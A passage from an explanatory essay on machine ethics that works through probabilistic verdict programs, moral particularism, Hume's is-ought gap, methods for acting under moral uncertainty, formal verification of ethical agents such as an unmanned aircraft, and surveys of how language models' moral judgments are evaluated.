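If the jury knows only that the bridge was slippery, the program averages over the two possibilities for Ian and gets 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.29. It finds Ian guilty beyond reasonable doubt if the probability is above 0.95 and not guilty if it is below 0.6. Between those values it gives no verdict, which Han and colleagues interpret as a need for more evidence.

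| What the jury knows | Probability of an intentional shove | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ian was running, and the bridge was slippery | 0.05 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was slippery | 0.29 | Not guilty |
| Neither fact | 0.597 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was dry | 0.80 | None |
| Ian wasn't running, and the bridge was dry | 0.97 | Guilty |

(Han and colleagues give 0.79 for the dry bridge, but their inputs yield 0.80. They don't discuss the case with no evidence, which follows from the same inputs.)

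The program handles missing information better than a rule that treats unknown facts as false. It doesn't infer that the bridge was dry just because nobody mentioned rain. It can also leave a question undecided, whereas a real jury that was 80% sure of guilt would have to acquit.

But the system can't tell a guilty Ian from an innocent one when the evidence against them is the same. It would convict all of 100 defendants who were on a dry bridge and weren't running, and about three of them would be innocent. The probabilities show how often to expect such mistakes but don't prevent any of them.

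The numbers are also invented for the example, and small changes to them can affect the verdict. If Han and colleagues had set the initial chance that Ian was running at 39% instead of 40%, the probability with no evidence would have been just over 0.6, and the program would have given no verdict. Han and colleagues say they don't mean to capture the full complexity of a court.

### Features the agent has no word for

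The program takes it as given that Ian shoved the man and infers only whether he meant to. It cannot represent the man jumping, fainting or falling by himself, so a doctor's testimony that the man had a weak heart would not change the 97%.

This is a different kind of ignorance from not knowing whether the bridge was slippery. The program can evaluate both possibilities for the bridge because it has a variable for it, but it has none for the man's heart, so it can't treat his health as unknown, look for evidence about it or warn the jury that the question is open.

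Another example by Han and colleagues shows how serious an omission can be. Five people in the path of a trolley might help each other off the track. Each has a 60% chance of getting help. Anyone who gets no help dies, and anyone who gets help still has a 40% chance of dying. A bystander can save all five by diverting the trolley towards one man.

Each of the five has a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% chance of dying, so the probability that all five die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five, gets about 0.54 deaths, and recommends leaving the switch alone because that is less than one. That figure can't be right, because an average of 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 people will die if the bystander does nothing. The program's moral rule has a term for the outcome in which all five die but none for the outcomes in which one, two, three or four do, so it counts those outcomes as no loss.

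Missing vocabulary also limits what an agent can learn. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, the moral judge must choose the reason for each correction from the fixed set of labels the agent uses to describe its situation. One label might mark a person on the bridge, and another a person drowning. If the bridge is about to collapse and no label covers that, the judge can't give the real reason. It could report that the agent should have waited "because someone is on the bridge", and the agent would then learn to wait even when the bridge is safe.

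The care robot's cautious rule about missed doses doesn't solve this, because the rule works only if the robot has a term for harm. A robot with no term for visitors might read out a patient's HIV medication in front of her neighbour. No rule about unknown facts would apply, because the robot has no way to represent whether a visitor is present.

The robot can sometimes detect that its records lack a relevant feature. If the nurse approves of the announcement on Monday and objects on Tuesday, and the robot's records of the two days are identical, the robot could ask for a new feature, as GenEth does. But it would first have to observe days with and without visitors, and the conflict wouldn't reveal that visitors were the missing feature.

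### Moral particularism

Particularists doubt that a designer could ever get the rules right by adding features and exceptions, even with perfect observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of their view holds that there may be some moral principles, but moral thought doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of them, and a perfect moral judge would need far more than principles.

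The main argument for particularism is holism about reasons, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy did most to develop. On this view, a feature that is a reason for an act in one case can be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but may be a reason for it if you are protesting an unjust law.

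Dancy's view is more radical than W. D. Ross's, which MedEthEx used. Ross thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else matters more. Dancy denies that a feature has to count the same way in every case.

John McDowell holds that people with good moral judgment see what a situation requires without applying universal principles. He also argues that acts we call cruel or kind may have no "shape" that someone could describe without moral terms. If so, a list of observable features would never capture what cruel acts have in common.

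The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) collects the replies. Holism doesn't show that moral knowledge is uncodifiable, because the ways reasons change could follow rules. Two rules cover the drug example: when something looks red, you should believe it is red if you haven't taken the drug, and blue if you have. Like McDowell's expert, a fluent speaker can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. Even if the meaning of "cruel" includes no descriptive pattern, somebody might still discover one among cruel acts.

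Almost everyone in this debate accepts that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference, a principle called supervenience. This seems to guarantee that a table listing every possible situation with its correct verdict exists in principle. Both sides agree that the table wouldn't count as a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. It wouldn't help the robot either, because supervenience applies to complete descriptions of situations, and two patients with the same record can still differ in whether someone has threatened them.

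### Rules that hold for the most part

Some philosophers keep moral generalisations but allow exceptions. Richard Holton suggests reading "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong". The extra clause means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong in normal conditions. Those conditions might not hold when a murderer is looking for your friend, or in a game where deceiving the other players is part of the fun.

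This is close to how default rules work, but a program can check only that none of its stored exceptions applies. It can't check "that's it", which requires that there be no other exceptions. So default rules let a designer state a moral rule without claiming that it is complete, but some exceptions may still be missing.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which is about language models as moral assistants, suggests a particularist framework because no moral precept seems to be valid everywhere. In this framework, precepts vary with the context, but the moral values behind them are fixed in advance. The difficult part is then deriving precepts from those values and a context. A particularist will object if the assistant does this with a finite set of rules, and if it uses a trained model, nobody may be able to say exactly what the model does.

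A system can also reason directly from cases, much as particularists recommend. They accept that a simpler case can show how a feature *might* matter in a harder one, though not how it must. Bruce McLaren's program TruthTeller compares pairs of ethical dilemmas and describes their relevant similarities and differences.

But the counting problem comes back when the robot judges by similarity. Suppose it decides case 6, the second refusal of an important pill, by copying the nurse's verdict in the case with the fewest differing features. Cases 1 and 5 tie, with one difference each. The verdict is to tell the nurse in case 1 and not to tell her in case 5. If we describe the same cases using "has changed her mind" in place of "refuses it today", the closest cases become 2 and 5, and the verdict in both is not to tell the nurse. The change of vocabulary turns a tie into the wrong answer, even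 though the robot has the same information and copies the same nurse.

The most practical reply is to keep the domain narrow. If a machine only dispenses pills to patients on one ward, experienced nurses might be able to list nearly everything that should affect its decisions. Particularism could be true of morality as a whole and still make little difference on that ward. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue more generally that people could not judge new cases as reliably as they do unless a limited number of features mattered in regular ways. Their critics reply that even wise people can fail in completely new circumstances, so the success people do have doesn't require a full set of exceptionless principles.

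A narrow domain has the same weakness. The list for the ward might omit fire alarms because they have nothing to do with pills, but an alarm could go off while the robot is blocking a doorway, waiting for a patient to swallow. Designers can reduce this risk by letting people interrupt the robot for reasons it can't represent. For example, the robot can follow the rule "stop when a nurse says stop" without being able to represent fires.

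### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the inference. Many philosophers have concluded that claims about what ought to be never follow from claims about what is.

The same holds in standard deontic logic, where consistent premises that don't contain the operator O never imply O*p* if *p* is an ordinary proposition that isn't a theorem. To prove this, take a possible world where all the premises are true and another where *p* is false. Let the second be the only ideal world for the first. O*p* is then false in the first world, but the premises are still true there because their truth doesn't depend on which worlds are ideal.

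The result excludes theorems because this logic makes every theorem obligatory, and it excludes conditional duties because they are true whenever their conditions are false. Neither exception gives the robot any guidance.

So a robot can't get its first moral rule from sensor data alone, however good its sensors are. Somebody has to supply a premise that connects facts to duties, such as the rule about refusals and serious harm or a rule about whose judgments to trust. Hume's gap between facts and duties is separate from the counting problem. The nurse's five verdicts avoid the gap because they are already "ought" statements, but eight rules still fit them.

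Facts still matter, because once the robot has the rule, whether it should call the nurse can depend entirely on what the pill is for. Moral claims could also still be true, and people could still know them. A box has a weight even though you can't derive it from premises that mention only the box's colour.

Hume's gap also doesn't refute naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties. Suppose being right just is maximising happiness. "Right" and "maximises happiness" would still differ in meaning, so no one could infer "this is right" from "this maximises happiness" by logic alone. The inference would need the identity as a further premise, and naturalists have to argue for it.

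Particularists can accept the gap without accepting that moral thinking needs general rules. On their view, someone who says "that's stealing, so it's wrong" is pointing out what makes the act wrong, not deriving a conclusion from the facts and an unstated principle. That may be a fair description of how people think, but a program that reaches its verdicts by proof can't work this way. If its premises describe the theft but contain no "ought", it can't derive that the thief should have left the goods alone.

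## Choosing when the agent is unsure which moral theory is right

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about which moral premises to give a program. Suppose Alice has £20 to spend on either a meal out or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do. She has a duty to buy the nets on one moral view, but another allows her to have the meal because duties to distant strangers aren't that strong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use this case in *Moral Uncertainty* to distinguish moral uncertainty from uncertainty about facts, since more information about bed nets wouldn't help Alice.

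*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) repeats two objections from Kyle Bogosian to building a single moral theory into an agent: disagreement about ethics makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and when opinion is this divided, any single theory is probably wrong. An agent can instead hold several theories, each with a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that the theory is correct. It then needs a rule for choosing what to do.

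### Favourites, averages and bargains

The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence, but the result depends on whether we count versions of a theory separately. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism and 10% sure of egoism, but who divides utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions. Each version gets 9%, so under this rule the person should follow egoism.

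Choosing the act that is most likely to be permissible avoids this problem but ignores how wrong each mistake would be. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan has medicine for a sick human and a sick chimpanzee, and is 50% sure that the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Giving all of it to either patient is fully permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it is slightly wrong on both views, but she should probably do so anyway, much as Jill should prescribe the drug that is certain not to be the best.

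MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an act, CW, represents how strong the reasons for the act are if that theory is correct. With credences *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the agent chooses the act *A* with the highest value of:

EC(*A*) = *p*₁ · CW₁(*A*) + … + *p*ₙ · CWₙ(*A*)

This is the expected-utility calculation with theories in place of possible facts. One argument for treating moral and factual doubts alike concerns Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

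Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, argue that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral theory, however much credence the agent has in false ones. But a designer who doesn't know the true theory can't program a robot to follow it.

Another approach treats the theories like people who have to reach a joint decision. Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates can make deals before they vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the mathematics of bargaining. For two theories, the agent maximises:

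(*u*₁(*A*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*A*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂

Here *u* is a theory's score for the act and *d* is its score if the bargaining fails, so each bracket is the theory's gain from a deal.

### Three acts, three winners

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give scores for a trolley case with three acts. Suppose the trolley is heading for five people, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a deontological theory that counts only the harm the agent causes:

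| Act | Utilitarianism (60%) | Deontology (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness | The same, with deontology's scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 | −2.2 | −16.6 |
| Divert it towards two people | −2 | −1 | −1.6 | −5.2 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

An agent that follows its favourite theory pushes the man. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness diverts the trolley.

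In the parliament, a vote without deals would give pushing a 60% chance and doing nothing a 40% chance. That lottery is worth −2.6 under utilitarianism and −2.4 under deontology. Diverting the trolley scores higher under both theories, so the delegates should agree on it.

The bargaining verdict depends on the disagreement point, *d*. If *d* is the worst score each theory could get, diverting the trolley gains 3 for each theory, while every other act gains nothing for one of them, so the agent diverts. (The full theory also allows lotteries between acts, but none does better here.) If *d* is what happens when the agent does nothing, every alternative is worse for deontology, so no bargain is possible and the agent does nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that how to identify the disagreement point is unclear, since no real bargaining takes place. They tentatively conclude that their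 approach is worse overall than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

Ecoffet and Lehman also trained agents in which each theory has a limited budget of votes to cast for or against acts. In this three-act case, they almost never diverted the trolley. Each theory used its whole budget on its favourite act, and the agent chose the act favoured by the theory with the higher credence.

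### Putting theories on one scale

The table's last column shows the main difficulty with averaging. Multiplying all of deontology's scores by 10 doesn't change the theory, which still ranks the acts in the same order with the same relative gaps, but the agent now chooses to do nothing. Utilitarianism measures harm to people and deontology measures something like the seriousness of a violation, and neither theory provides a way to convert between the two.

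One solution is to rescale each theory's scores so that every set has the same variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. With five people on the track, the two theories' original scores happen to have equal variance, so the agent diverts the trolley whether or not somebody has multiplied one set by 10.

But the verdict can then depend on acts that no theory recommends. In a simpler case, the agent can divert the trolley towards one person (−1 under both theories) or do nothing (−5 under utilitarianism, 0 under deontology). With the same credences, it diverts. Suppose the agent can also press a button that sets off a disaster (−300 under utilitarianism, −10 under deontology). Rescaling now shrinks utilitarianism's four-point gap between diverting and doing nothing to about 0.03, and deontology's one-point gap to about 0.22. The agent therefore does nothing, although it would never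 have pressed the button. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their experiments.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that direct comparisons between moral theories often make sense. Suppose Rebecca is torn between two theories of a good life, one based on pleasure and the other on self-realisation. She can live entirely by one theory, or choose a life with one fewer cocktail than the most pleasant life and one fewer morning of contemplation than the most fulfilled life. The middle life seems clearly best, so she must be able to compare the two theories at least roughly.

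That is a good reply to anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless, but rough comparisons won't settle closer cases. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking people what an agent should do in many morally uncertain situations and inferring a common scale from their answers. The scale would then reflect those people's moral judgments, which the theories were supposed to guide.

### A theory with extreme stakes

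*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot in a burning building. In the room on the right, a collapsed person will die unless the robot controls the flames. Four people may be behind a closed door on the left, but there is a 50% chance that they have already got out. The robot has time for only one room.

Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. The robot's deontological theory favours the person it can see. It has only 1% credence in that theory, but the scores are enormous:

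| Act | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

So the robot goes right, against a theory in which it has 99% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can always happen when an agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, because an added theory with any credence, however small, can decide the ranking if its scores are large enough.

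They propose dropping the most extreme scores for each act before averaging. If the robot drops up to 10% of its credence at each end, it discards the deontological scores and goes left. Using the median score completely prevents extreme scores from dominating the choice, but the choice then always follows any theory with more than half the credence. An agent 51% sure that an act is slightly better than the alternative would do it despite a 49% chance that it is gravely wrong.

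A defender of averaging can point out that ordinary expected utility has the same trouble with tiny chances of enormous losses, so the problem isn't unique to moral theories. The result also depends on the deontological scores, which Szabo and colleagues call a numerical proxy for the force of an obligation. If the designer had entered −100 and −10 instead, the totals would be −1.99 for the left room and −2.08 for the right, and the robot would go left. The designer should ask what justified the larger numbers before discarding the theory.

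### Being unsure about the rule

A designer may also be unsure whether to average, trim or bargain. The designer could then be unsure which rule to use for handling that uncertainty, and so on without end.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that doubt may be possible at any level even if nobody has doubts at every level. People can barely make sense of the fourth level, let alone an infinite series. An agent can move up the levels until it reaches a rule it has no doubts about, and follow that rule. They concede that this method never lets an agent act on a rule it finds very likely but not certain.

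The regress won't prevent a program from choosing, because the program stops at the last level its designers wrote. Someone can still challenge the rule at that level, but they could challenge any way of choosing, including "do whatever you like".

### Combining values, possibilities and people

A system may have to combine several goods, several possible situations and several people's opinions. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give a formal model that keeps these apart. An agent faces a set of options in a context, and four functions lead to a choice:

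| Function | What it does | What it may have to combine |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | Picks out each option's morally relevant features | Possible contexts, and views about what is relevant |
| *v* | Gives each option a value | Different goods, or different people's interests |
| *a* | Selects the permissible options | Rival standards of permissibility |
| *d* | Chooses among them | Different people's rankings |

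Combining goods or interests in *v* is value aggregation. Combining possible contexts or moral views is uncertainty aggregation, which they write as:

*u*(*A*) = Σ Pr(*c*, *v*) · *v*(*A*, *c*)

This extends expected choiceworthiness to cover uncertainty about the facts by averaging over every combination of a context *c* and a way of valuing options *v*. Combining people's rankings is choice aggregation, which usually belongs in *d*.

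Their example is a system that decides whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing the post protects the child but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect the child. If *v* counts favourable features, removal scores 1 and leaving the post up scores 2. If *a* requires two favourable features, the system must leave the post up. If *a* rules out every option with an unfavourable feature, neither option is permissible.

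(The paper lists only the child's nudity as relevant to removal, but then counts the photograph's historical value against removal as well.)

Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking people what to do, as many alignment researchers prefer, only moves these moral choices elsewhere. Somebody still has to decide whom to ask, how much weight each answer gets, and which voting rule to use. A vote is also sometimes the wrong method. For instance, if a phone's owner wants it to block nude images, other users' opinions shouldn't override hers.

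A vote can also hide what people disagree about. Suppose three moderators would each leave the photograph up only if its historical value outweighs the child's dignity and the readers are adults:

| Moderator | Does historical value outweigh dignity? | Are the readers adults? | Leave it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

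If the moderators vote only on the verdict, the site removes the photograph, even though most of them accept each reason for leaving it up. Moderator 2, one of the two who voted "no", relied on a claim about the readers' age that the site could check. If the readers are adults, moderator 2 should switch sides. A system that collected only verdicts would miss this. The Jiminy advisor is less prone to this problem because it keeps each stakeholder's arguments separate.

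A theory's popularity is just as easy to confuse with its probability. Szabo and colleagues define credence as how far a society supports a theory, and object to extreme theories partly because letting 1% overrule 99% is undemocratic. That objection makes sense if the numbers are shares of public support. But if 1% is the probability that an act is a moral catastrophe, ignoring it could be reckless, however few people hold the view. A designer has to know whether the system's numbers measure support or probability before deciding whether to trim them.

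### Several theories in one file format

*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) presents Genet, a common format for storing ethical theories. Its three layers are a general template, base theories such as utilitarianism, and versions adapted to a particular person or business. Each file lists principles and records whom the machine acts for, which beings matter morally, and whether consequences decide what is right. It also records how much weight a request keeps when the person making it is drunk or distressed.

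They wrote files for four theories and worked through three cases by hand:

| Case | Utilitarianism | Egoism | Christian divine command | Kantianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway train | Divert it | Divert it | Don't | Don't |
| A drunk alcoholic asks her care robot for another drink | Refuse | Refuse | Either | Serve it |
| A smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana | Tell the police | Tell the parents | Tell the police | Tell the police |

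In the train case, the machine acts for the railway company. Egoism therefore favours diverting the train, because one death would bring the company less bad publicity than five.

The format makes it easy to swap theories, and a file takes up only a few kilobytes. But much of the moral reasoning happens outside the file. The Kantian file contains little more than the labels "universallyWillable" and "mereMeans". Rautenbach and Keet themselves supply the surprising argument that refusing the woman the drink treats her as a mere means, so another program could read the same file and refuse her.

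Genet also doesn't resolve moral uncertainty, because an agent uses one theory at a time. Its principles label things as good or bad but don't specify how good or bad, so a program couldn't calculate expected choiceworthiness from them. If two principles within a theory conflict, the system reports the conflict to the user without resolving it.

### Asking people, or doing nothing

Baum and Slavkovik list similar fallbacks for when no option is permissible. The agent can choose the least objectionable option, ask a person or postpone acting. It could do the same whenever its theories disagree. Asking a person keeps someone responsible for the hardest decisions, and that person may notice something the agent can't represent.

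Doing nothing isn't neutral, however. In the three-act trolley case, it is the option deontology ranks highest, so an agent that did nothing whenever its theories disagreed would act as deontology recommends, even with only 1% credence in it. Waiting can also be fatal. The firefighters can reach the robot in about five minutes, but by then the room on the right will have burnt out, and the robot needs those full five minutes to break down the door on the left.

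Asking for help has drawbacks even when there is time. Rautenbach and Keet's four theories conflict in all three of their cases, so a machine that held all four would have asked every time. The person who answers may also be no better able to decide than Alice, who knew all the facts and still couldn't.

A more flexible design would score asking under each theory, like any other option. If a patient refuses a vitamin, a care robot can wait an hour for the nurse with little loss under any theory. Asking is then like splitting Susan's medicine, slightly worse than the best act under each theory but much safer than guessing. For the firefighting robot, waiting would presumably score very low under both theories, so it should choose a room.

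## Checking moral models by proof and by test

Once somebody has chosen an agent's rules and ranking, engineers can check whether its program follows them. They can test the program on examples, but that covers only the cases they think of. With formal verification, they can prove mathematically that the program meets a specification in every case the specification describes.

### Proving that an aircraft follows its ranking

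*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) verifies an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The same researchers had set out the method in an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

In normal flight, the agent uses ready-made plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the legal rules for pilots. If no plan applies, or a plan isn't working, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent then ranks the new plans by the most serious concern each might violate, and considers lesser concerns only to break ties. Any number of small violations therefore ranks as better than one graver violation. The ranking also ignores probability, so a slight risk of hitting somebody counts the same as a near-certainty.

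In the scenario they verified, another aircraft is flying straight at the agent's. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans (a higher rank means a more serious concern):

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the rule about turning right (2) |
| Return to base | Hitting an aircraft (4) |
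| Make an emergency landing | Breaking the rule about staying above 500 feet (2), hitting objects on the ground (3), hitting an aircraft (4) |

The agent should turn left and, if that fails, return to base.

To verify this, they used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a property holds in all of them. This one checks the actual code that the agent will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the checking doesn't slow the agent down, because it happens before the aircraft flies. The intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so the checker had to cover both the success and the failure of each plan.

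There was one property for each of the four concerns. The property for hitting an aircraft, φ₄, was:

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate(φ₄))

Here □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes that". The formula therefore means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, it also believes that every plan it hasn't tried risks this. All four properties held. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered only 54 states, and Dennis and colleagues leave open how well the method scales.

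The four properties don't quite guarantee the best choice. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. All four properties still hold because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, but the landing is worse because it also risks violating two other ethical concerns. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of the same kind could show that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

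### What the proof takes for granted

The 2016 proof shows that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". It therefore takes the ranking, the planner's labels and the list of plans as given. If the planner labels a field as empty when somebody is walking across it, the aircraft may land there and kill the walker without violating any proved property, because the agent believed the field was empty. The proof also still holds if the agent lands on a road because the planner overlooked a safe field.

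A mistake in the ranking is just as invisible to the proof. In another scenario from the earlier paper, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The ranks in the printed program run in the opposite order from those in the description:

| Option | What it puts at risk | Highest rank as described | Highest rank in the printed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The aircraft itself and the runway lights | 2 | 4 |
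| Turn right | The aircraft itself and a person | 3 | 4 |
| Continue straight on | A manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turns left, so the printed numbers are probably just a misprint. But an agent using those numbers would drive into the manned aircraft, and we could still prove that it followed its ranking.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, relate this to the engineers' distinction between verification, which is checking whether they built the system correctly, and validation, which is checking whether they built the correct system. They suggest validating a ranking by checking it against scenarios where people agree on the answer. For example, an aircraft making an emergency landing might be able to use an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines or a field with people in it. Dennis and Fisher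 checked every combination of these options and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

Such checks can find mistakes that the designers missed. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that applied the doctrine of double effect. It was supposed to evacuate people whenever there was a fire, but at night it wouldn't. People needed the lights on to see their way out. The designers had valued people's safety at 10 and turning on the lights at −1, because it used electricity. Turning on the lights was therefore a bad effect used as a means to a good one, which the doctrine forbids.

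Some researchers argue that a system is correct if the people it affects have approved its values. Such approval wouldn't have helped here, because each line of the model looked reasonable and even the designers didn't foresee the result.

The designers couldn't at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. It would then be a side effect, because people could still see even if the lights used no power. This solves the house example, but a modeller could excuse pushing the onlooker off the footbridge in the same way, by entering the death as a further consequence of the collision that stops the train.

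Proofs are easiest when the rules are explicit. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) recommends that agents that learn how to apply their ethical rules be checked while they run, because the results of learning are unpredictable. Researchers have also begun to verify systems that weren't designed as ethical reasoners. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao evaluated a deontic logic with time on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend.

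### Running ethical theories through a theorem prover

A designer may want to check the logic and the ethical theory as well as the agent. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method for doing this with existing theorem provers. LogiKEy has three layers: a deontic logic, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and particular applications. If an application gives a strange result, the designer can change the theory or the logic.

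LogiKEy defines each deontic logic's operators in higher-order logic, a very expressive language that provers such as Isabelle/HOL already handle. This saves a lot of work, because no one has to write a new prover for each logic. For example, LogiKEy can define "it ought to be that *p*" as "*p* is true in every ideal world". The prover then looks for proofs, and a companion program called a model finder looks for situations in which all the premises are true.

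Benzmüller and colleagues tested this on European data protection law, using four statements with the same structure as Chisholm's paradox:

1. A company ought to process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed someone's data unlawfully, it ought to erase the data.
3. If it has processed the data lawfully, it ought to keep the data.
4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The third comes from the company's agreement with its customer. In standard deontic logic, the prover found a contradiction within milliseconds. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the prover also proved a duty to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. In system E, a logic by Lennart Åqvist that ranks worlds from better to worse, the model finder produced a situation in which all four statements are true, and the duty to kill Mary no longer followed.

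System E still has the weakness that left Jones with a duty to announce a visit he wasn't going to make. In the best worlds, the company processed Peter's data lawfully and kept it, so the logic implies that the company ought to keep the data. A program that checks compliance would need to determine what the company ought to do *given* that it broke the law.

The method also has practical limits. Higher-order logic is undecidable, but Benzmüller and colleagues find that this often doesn't prevent useful experiments. One logic of action and time caused problems because it requires infinite models, and the model finders search only finite ones.

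Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, used the approach on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. It goes roughly like this:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
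4. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
5. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

The argument wasn't valid as Gewirth stated it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises about goodness and interference, and replace "ought implies can" with the principle that if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. With these changes, an ordinary laptop can check the proof in under a second. The model finder also confirmed that the premises are consistent.

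The added premise about goodness matters most. Under it, anything possible that an agent necessarily regards as good is obligatory. Gewirth claimed to derive morality from non-moral considerations alone, but this premise already contains an "ought". Someone can accept every inference in the proof and still reject the premise, because they think that my valuing my freedom gives nobody else a duty to respect it. So the machine check doesn't settle whether Gewirth was right, but it makes the disagreement much easier to locate.

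*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) also uses Isabelle/HOL, for a version of Kant's test. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) applies it to Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. One way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Parent and Benzmüller's work suggests that weakening transitivity might be enough to avoid it, without giving transitivity up completely.

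### Matching human verdicts

Language models give moral verdicts without an explicit store of rules, so researchers have no premises to put into a prover. They mostly test the models by example. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Snoswell and colleagues searched several databases and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers.

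| What the papers evaluated | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Whether its verdicts match a reference answer | 52 |
| Whether its verdicts are consistent | 28 |
| The quality of its reasoning | 27 |
| How it weighs the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Whether users can steer it towards a different moral outlook | 13 |
| Whether its verdicts are reasonable, even if they don't match a reference answer | 10 |
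| Whether it recognises that it needs more information | 3 |

Snoswell and colleagues object that nearly all the test cases come with the relevant facts already picked out. For example, a question might say that a patient refuses her heart medicine because she wrongly believes it is poison. The question's writer has already selected these three important facts from a morning that also included breakfast, small talk and television. By their count, only one paper had models find such facts themselves in a raw stream of information.

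They also argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer to match, because reasonable people disagree. Combining people's answers doesn't solve this, since different methods give different results and the combined verdicts can be inconsistent, as when the three moderators voted on the war photograph.

A high score is also weak evidence about how a model will judge new cases. Eight rules fitted all five of the nurse's verdicts, and a language model could likewise match every reference answer using a method that gives wrong answers in other cases. The test questions may also have been in its training data, since 66 of the papers used fixed sets of cases.

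Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable agent's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable ones. (They write that nobody has yet studied the first of these, although their own count includes ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable.)

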